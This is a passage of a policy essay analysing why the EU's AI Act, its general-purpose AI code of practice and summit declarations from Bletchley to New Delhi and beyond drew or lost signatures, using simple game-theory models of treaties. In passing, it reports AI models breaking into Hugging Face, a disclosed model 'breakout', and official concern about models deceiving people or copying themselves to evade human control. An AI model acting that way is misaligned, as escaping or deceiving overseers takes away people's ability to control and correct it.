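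Germany's move is harder to call bandwagoning because the result wasn't yet settled. Germany and the other three governments could still have blocked the Act together. The compromise that Wissing accepted explains the move better, and Germany's divided coalition government may also help explain it. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, welcomed the approval in a statement from his ministry (BMWK, 2024).

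France had argued for lighter rules to protect a European alternative to the large American companies. On 26 February, less than four weeks after the vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment in it. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. Mistral had an ordinary commercial reason for the deal, and its complaint about compliance costs may still have been sincere, but France's case for an exception looked weaker afterwards.

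### What signing the code gives a company

Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

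The code is similar in form to the one France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, since it binds only the companies that adopt it. Unlike their proposal, the Act still applies to companies that don't adopt the code.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. All the large companies that had signed were still listed. The table compares the choices of companies that had made relevant statements beforehand.

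| Company | Earlier position | Choice in summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits of the amended SB 1047 likely outweighed its costs | Signed in full |
| OpenAI | Asked the White House for voluntary federal testing | Signed in full |
| Microsoft | Aimed to "find a way to be supportive" | Signed in full |
| Mistral | Asked for a two-year delay to the Act | Signed in full |
| Google | Feared that the rules would slow AI in Europe | Signed in full, repeating the warning |
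| xAI | Elon Musk, its owner, had endorsed SB 1047 | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Called the Commission's work on models bad for innovation | Refused |

Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha also signed the full code, so both start-ups whose interests had influenced governments in 2023 accepted it.

OpenAI's decision to sign the code fits its earlier preference for voluntary arrangements, though a law backed this one. Within weeks, OpenAI also used the code outside Europe, asking Newsom to treat companies that signed it as complying with California's rules.

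Early in July 2025 the heads of large European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) recounts. Mistral was among the companies asking for a delay, and the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral's decision to sign the code was consistent with its request, which concerned when the Act should apply, not how to comply once it did. A company can sensibly want the law later and still choose the cheapest way of obeying it now, much as Wisconsin's employers made the best of their state's unemployment insurance.

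Google did the same in one step. It continued to criticise the rules, so its signature is better evidence of its view of the alternative than of its opinion of the rules.

xAI's choice is the most informative of the signatures because it separated the parts of the code. The company said that the Act and the code had a portion that promoted safety but that the rest was "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This agrees with Musk's support for SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes and had nothing on copyright. It is not evidence of much sacrifice. xAI would have had to meet the Act's safety duties anyway, and avoiding the other two chapters spared it promises about training data that it clearly disliked. It still has to show by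 other means that it meets the Act's demands on transparency and copyright.

### Why refusing can be as consistent as signing

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code of practice. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the Act. According to DIGIT, he also cited the letter in which more than 40 European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation. Kroet (2025) noted that Meta had already accused the Commission of stifling innovation with its work on these rules.

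The AI Act binds both the companies that signed the code and Meta, which did not, so signing is a choice between two ways of complying, not a vote on AI safety. A company does better to sign if the code's demands beyond the law would burden it less than proving compliance another way, including the extra scrutiny that would bring.

Suppose y is 3 for everyone. A developer that already publishes a safety plan and tests its models might have an x of 1, so it signs. A developer that reads the code as adding heavy duties might have an x of 5, so it refuses. Both are acting consistently with their earlier statements, and both may intend to obey the law fully. A company that had denounced the code as going beyond the Act and then signed it would have had more to explain.

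Meta may really have had a larger x than its rivals. It was then releasing its main models with open weights, and a developer can't easily monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can download. A safety chapter written with closed models in mind would be awkward for such a company. The complaint about scope is harder to assess. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of national representatives, judged the code an adequate way to comply with the Act, but the code could still demand more than the Act does. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), describes the code as non-binding, so Meta was free to act on its own reading of the law.

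Meta's consistent refusal to sign the code showed little commitment at first, because on 18 July the company looked less isolated than it later did. OpenAI had said that it would sign, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called it "likely" that his company would, in a Reuters interview carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google and Anthropic had not yet announced their decisions. By 1 August, Google, Anthropic and xAI had joined, and Meta was the only leading Western developer that had not.

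The refusal became financially riskier a year later, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). At that pace, the maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion. If staying outside the code raised the chance of such a fine by one percentage point, it would add about $68 million in expected cost.

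Meta still did not sign. In the example, the start of enforcement might raise y from 3 to 4, which is not enough to persuade a company with an x of 5 to sign. Reversing a public position also has a cost, c, so the company would sign only if y exceeded x + c.

The questions give an unusual pattern when applied to Meta between July 2025 and the autumn of 2026. The text of the code had not changed, so Meta's objections still stood. Not signing had become worse for Meta. The stop-the-clock campaign had failed to delay the rules on models, and the other leading developers were on the opposite side. There was also new evidence about risk, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Meta had disclosed a breakout of its own. Three of the four answers pointed towards signing, but Meta still did not sign.

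Meta's continued refusal to sign is decent evidence of commitment, though if the breakouts made strict safety measures more reasonable, Meta showed poor judgement by not changing its position. The US administration also made it easier for Meta to hold out. It had criticised the Commission for forcing American companies to sign, so refusing pleased the government that mattered most to Meta.

### A signature on another code

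In late July 2026 Meta signed the European code on the transparency of AI-generated content. The code covers how companies mark and label images, text and video made with AI, so signing it does not necessarily mean that Meta had given way. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the signatories, with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The text was different, so the signature was not a reversal. Markus Reinisch, who runs Meta's public policy in Europe, pointed out in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that the company had set out its own approach to labelling in February 2024. He also warned that a growing array of labels would overwhelm people. PPC Land drew the same distinction between the two codes and added that a company outside the labelling code may have to defend its methods separately before market authorities in each country, while the model rules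 have a single enforcer in Brussels. In the terms used above, the labelling code had a larger y than the model code, and probably a smaller x for a company that was already labelling, so the same rule could lead Meta to refuse one code and sign the other.

### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 the Commission rejected the call for a two-year delay, but in November it proposed delays of its own. These were part of the "digital omnibus", a package to reduce business costs that also amends the EU's rules on privacy, cookies and data. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the expected saving at €5 billion by 2029.

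Some governments that had approved the Act were asking for this. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause. On 18 November, the day before the Commission published the package, France and Germany backed a twelve-month delay to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure.

Talks between the Parliament and the Council on changes to the AI Act broke down in the spring of 2026, then succeeded on 7 May. Parliament approved the changes in June, and the Council gave its final approval at the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year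 later than first planned (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

The omnibus loosened the Act, but legislators also used it to add a ban on AI applications that make sexualised deepfakes, as Köver (2026) reported at the time of the deal in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The omnibus did not remove the high-risk duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought itself time.

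The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy had wanted the Act to concentrate on uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct. By the summer of 2026 regulators could enforce the duties on models but not most of the duties on high-risk uses. The three governments still wanted lighter rules, but for high-risk uses rather than for models.

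Timing probably explains some of this. When the governments voted in February 2024, the high-risk duties were more than two years away, so supporting them demanded little at the time. Those duties would fall on thousands of companies, including European manufacturers that their governments have long listened to, while the strictest model rules fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. The unanimous vote did not make the high-risk rules harder to amend, because the Council needs only a qualified majority to pass or amend a law of this kind.

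Google has continued to criticise the regime since joining it. When it signed the labelling code in July 2026, it warned that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's aims of competitiveness and simplification. But the large companies have not withdrawn from the 2025 code, which would have had more serious consequences for them than criticism.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts supports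 it, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

The office still started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests but does not name the recipients. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, wanted the office to go further and complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

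The office also has to consider how the US government will react. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's digital markets rules. If the Commission hesitates to fine an American developer, Meta risks less by staying outside the code than the maximum fine suggests, and the companies that signed get less protection than they expected.

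Meta's models have meanwhile moved into the strictest category. In October it presented Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. It had not decided whether to publish the weights. Publishing them would not excuse Meta from the safety duties, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*, but the new Muse models came too late to get this extra time. Meta must therefore satisfy the AI Office with evidence of its own choosing. If the office readily accepts that evidence, other developers will have less reason to sign the next version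 of the code.

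## International declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, France, Germany and Italy signed a declaration that AI models could do catastrophic harm. At the time, all three were trying to keep binding rules for such models out of the EU's AI Act. They could do both because the declaration imposed no duties. Governments have since held further AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text, then signed the New Delhi one a year later.

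### Who signed what

| Text | Signatories | US | UK | China | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | None named; support for safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Help with weapons, evasion of human oversight, a plan for risk thresholds |
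| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | None named; praise for the earlier summits |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None named; security, through voluntary measures |

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together and develop safety policies, but accepted that their approaches might differ. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, went further that week. Their leaders met AI companies and agreed to cooperate on testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul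 Declaration six months later.

Ministers from 27 countries gave the fullest account of severe risk at any of the summits. Their Seoul statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), described models that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to work with companies to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Companies separately pledged at Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

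The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories listed access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainable development among their concerns, and on safety they mainly commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. The signatories (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) include 21 of the 27 countries whose ministers had planned nine months earlier to work on thresholds.

Safety almost disappeared as a subject at New Delhi. The text reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses "voluntary" ten times but never "safe" or "safety". The signatories recognised the importance of security and of industry-led measures. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the declaration, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the number of endorsers had reached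 91 within a week.

The declarations thus covered severe harm less as they gained signatories, although the hosts' interests explain part of the change. India wanted to talk about development (The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and a text on access to AI should not be judged as a failed attempt to address catastrophe.

### The refusals in Paris

The American government gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions widespread speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion also put Washington off. The text refers to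 gender equality and linguistic diversity, and President Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes three weeks before the summit.

Britain said it did not sign the Paris statement because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Five months later, a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated these reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a Downing Street spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US." According to the Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025), Downing Street also denied that the decision was linked to reported American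 complaints about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

Some evidence supports Britain's denial that it was following Washington. Britain signed a sustainability agreement at the same summit, which it is unlikely to have done if its objections came from there. The text it refused to sign had dropped most of what Britain had put on the agenda at Bletchley, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that the refusal could be a defence of that legacy. Three days after refusing, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its complaint about national security but also brought its vocabulary closer to Washington's.

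But Britain's stated reasons were weak. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The other five G7 countries signed, so Britain would have been the only G7 country not to sign if the United States had. Prime Minister Keir Starmer was in Washington sixteen days later to discuss trade. The strongest evidence against the stated reasons came a year later, when Britain signed the New Delhi text. That text has less on global governance than the Paris one and nothing on national security, so Britain's objections applied even more to it.

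Britain probably did dislike the Paris text, and the American refusal made it much easier to act on that dislike.

### Why wide agreements are usually shallow

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models how many countries will stay in an agreement that costs them something. Suppose N identical countries can each cut pollution. Every unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

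A country acting alone cuts until the next unit costs as much as that unit is worth to it. The next unit costs q and is worth 1, so the country cuts 1. If k countries form a group and decide together, they count the benefit to all k of them, and each cuts k. The group cuts k² in total and the outsiders cut N − k, which gives each member

k² + (N − k) − k²/2 = k²/2 + (N − k)

If a member leaves, the other k − 1 members now cut only k − 1 each. The one that left cuts 1, at a cost of 1/2, and receives

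(k − 1)² + (N − k + 1) − 1/2 = (k − 1)² + 1/2 + (N − k)

N − k cancels from both sides, so a member stays only if k²/2 is at least (k − 1)² + 1/2. This simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only for groups up to k = 3.

| Members k | Staying: k²/2 | Leaving: (k − 1)² + 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

With ten countries, each would get 50 if they all cooperated and 9.5 if they all acted alone. When the stable group of three forms, each member gets 11.5 and each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5, so the outsiders do better than the countries that cooperate.

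A wide agreement can survive if it requires smaller cuts. Suppose all ten countries promise to cut 1 + x instead of 1, and the rest keep their promise even if one leaves. A country that leaves and cuts only 1 saves x + x²/2 in costs and loses x in benefits, so it gains x²/2. If x is 0.1, the gain is 0.005, and a little embarrassment is enough to keep everyone in. If x is 9, the amount that would be best for all ten, the gain is 40.5. Embarrassment worth 0.5 can sustain an x of at most 1.

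George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point about real treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Since states comply with most treaties, some scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues answered that states comply because most treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it changes what states would otherwise do, and argued that deep agreements need stronger penalties. The AI summits fit this account well. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, and the EU was already writing its Act, so the declaration called for little change in their policies.

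Several of the assumptions fit AI poorly, though. Countries are far from identical, since only a few have frontier developers and most of the 91 signatories at New Delhi have none to restrain. Barrett's model allows a group of two, and an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the frontier. But the model also assumes that a country's effort never weakens its position relative to another, and the United States and China each fear that holding back would give the other a lead.

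The linear benefit is also doubtful, because one uncontrolled model could harm everybody, however careful the other countries had been. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared such cases to a sea wall around an island, which protects people only up to its lowest point. Raising your section is worthwhile only if your neighbours raise theirs, so the problem is closer to the assurance game that conditional pledges depend on than to Barrett's game.

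Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth against what states would do without it, so their measure needs a fairly stable baseline. In AI, that baseline changes quickly. Thresholds agreed in 2024 would have stopped nothing that year, but they might well have stopped something by the summer of 2026.

### Agreement abroad and agreement at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a government negotiates with other governments while also negotiating with the people at home whose support it needs. The government's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that those people would accept. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A narrow win-set makes a deal less likely, but it also helps in bargaining, because a negotiator can truthfully say that people at home would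 reject further concessions.

The spatial model gives a rough idea of the size of a win-set. If the fallback is no agreement, placed at 0, a government whose supporters have an ideal point of 2 accepts any text up to 4, just as a governor at 2 would have signed any bill up to 4. If every government has to agree, the one with the lowest ideal point sets the limit. Twenty-eight governments with ideal points between 2 and 8 can agree on any text up to 4, but if a government at 0.5 joins them, the limit falls to 1.

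On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Signing the summit's declaration committed him to nothing his supporters had not already accepted. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Trump's supporters included technology investors who opposed regulation and conservatives who opposed diversity programmes. The Paris statement was weak on regulation, so the investors had little to fear from it, but its social aims fell outside the new win-set. The change of administration was enough to change the American position, without anyone in government having to be persuaded.

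Nothing from 2023 prevented a new US president from dropping the policy, because the declarations had not gone to the Senate and there was no treaty to withdraw from.

The wording of the New Delhi declaration brought the United States back. The text leaves out safety and the words "inclusive", "sustainable" and "diversity", and its signatories promised to respect national sovereignty. India got the United States, China, Russia and Iran to sign the same text by leaving out most of what any of them could have objected to.

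### New calls in the autumn of 2026

After the summer's break-ins, a smaller group of governments backed a stronger text. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders or ministers from 18 other countries and the head of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed levels of capability.

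The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the missing powers. Few of the signatories have a frontier developer that the rules would constrain.

On 9 November France hosted a meeting that produced another text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government, which calls it a declaration, lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, France and Japan signed this time, along with Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

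The November text is more demanding than the one from New Delhi. Developers committed to being able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and governments committed to offering whistleblowers confidential channels and publishing the results of their evaluations. The text is still less demanding than the September call, because it omits the proposed institution and the capability thresholds, and the signatories promised only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports "would help".

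The United States led a declaration of its own the same month, meant to stop unauthorised transfers and misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Britain, Japan, India and Australia were among the ten signatories. Washington will evidently sign international agreements on AI that protect its lead.

Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker an AI agreement that includes both the United States and China (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*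 (2026) describes the proposed Manchester Compact as covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

The G20 works by consensus, so its least ambitious member will set the limit. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan depends on support from Washington and Beijing, and Politico reported American reservations in early December. Human control as a bare principle would probably fall within every member's win-set. Independent checks are harder to agree on, because the Trump administration has so far preferred that companies hire their own auditors under a voluntary accord.

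### Does a signature bind?

Governments usually comply with agreements they sign, but that alone doesn't show that signing changed their behavior. Suppose five countries already intend to leave trade payments unrestricted and five don't. If only the first five sign a promise to do so, every signatory will leave payments unrestricted and no other country will, even though the promise changed nothing.

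Beth Simmons (2000) studied a real promise of this kind in *International Law and State Behavior*. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept an article of its charter that forbids restrictions on payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons found that governments that had accepted it later imposed fewer restrictions, even when economic conditions gave them reason to impose more, and concluded that the commitment restrained them. Jana von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the Fund encouraged countries to sign once they were ready to comply. After she allowed for this selection, most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with otherwise similar countries and still found an effect, so the dispute remains unresolved.

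The AI summits seem to fit von Stein's account better. The closest test is the United States, which signed at Bletchley and Seoul and then elected a government with different preferences. If its signatures had bound it, some of the earlier policy should have survived. The Trump administration kept the government's AI testing body but removed "safety" from its name, and did not take up the thresholds in Paris. Declarations are a weak test, however, because the Bletchley text, unlike the Fund's article, is not a legal obligation.

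There is better evidence that some governments keep promises even when doing so harms their interests. The International Criminal Court began work in 2002, and the United States, which had not joined, feared that the Court would prosecute American soldiers. The United States asked other governments to sign agreements not to hand Americans over to it, and Congress threatened to cut military aid to members of the Court that refused. Signing would have undermined the treaty that many of them had just ratified.

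Judith Kelley's *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007) examines which members of the International Criminal Court gave in to US pressure to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to it. Many governments signed, but many others refused, and some, such as Brazil and South Africa, lost US aid as a result. Support for the Court explained part of the pattern. Kelley also found that members with a strong rule of law at home were especially likely to refuse, which suggests that they valued keeping a commitment for its own sake. Refusals by NATO members are weaker evidence than those by poorer countries because NATO members were exempt from the loss of aid.

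Kelley's design avoids much of the selection problem because the governments came under pressure to break promises they had already made. No one has yet pressed the signatories of an AI declaration in this way. If the United States threatened trade measures against the countries behind the September call, their responses would be much stronger evidence of commitment than their signatures.

### Britain and the United States under the four questions

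| Move | Text | Fallback | Odds | Evidence about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US refuses Paris, 2025 | Social aims added, severe risks gone | No binding agreement | Adoption certain | Little bearing on its objections |
| UK refuses Paris, 2025 | Severe risks gone | The same | Adoption certain, but without the US | Gave more reason to want a strong text |
| US signs New Delhi, 2026 | Social aims and safety language gone | The same | Adoption certain | Little bearing |
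| UK signs New Delhi, 2026 | Less on governance than in Paris | The same | Adoption certain, now with the US | Gave more reason to want a strong text |
| UK signs Paris, November 2026 | Evaluations, shutdown, incident reports | The same | The US absent | The summer's break-ins |

The odds mean something different for a declaration, since no single government's signature decides whether the others adopt it. A government that only wanted to be with the majority would have signed every text, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused the 2025 Paris statement, which 58 countries had accepted. In Waltz's sense, though, bandwagoning means joining the stronger power, and in Paris the strongest power, the United States, was not with the majority.

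On that reading the American moves need no bandwagoning. The change of government explains the refusal, and the new wording explains the return.

Britain's behavior is harder to explain. Its refusal to sign is consistent with the change in the text, but its signature at New Delhi is not, because the text had by then moved further from what Britain had asked for. Only the American position had changed in a direction that explains the switch. The most likely explanation is that Britain followed Washington, but it also had reason to please India, with which it had signed a trade agreement in July 2025.

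Britain's signing of a safety declaration in November 2026 points the other way, since the United States had not signed it. New evidence about risk is a good explanation. At the end of that month Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute saying that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The letter came three weeks after Britain signed, but the break-ins came before. Britain had also stayed off September's more demanding call, perhaps to keep its standing with Washington and Beijing as a broker.

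Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has put an international agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Passing the law first would place some burden on Britain whatever other countries did, and would show them that Britain meant to keep its side of an agreement. Waiting lets the least willing member of the G20 partly determine British policy.
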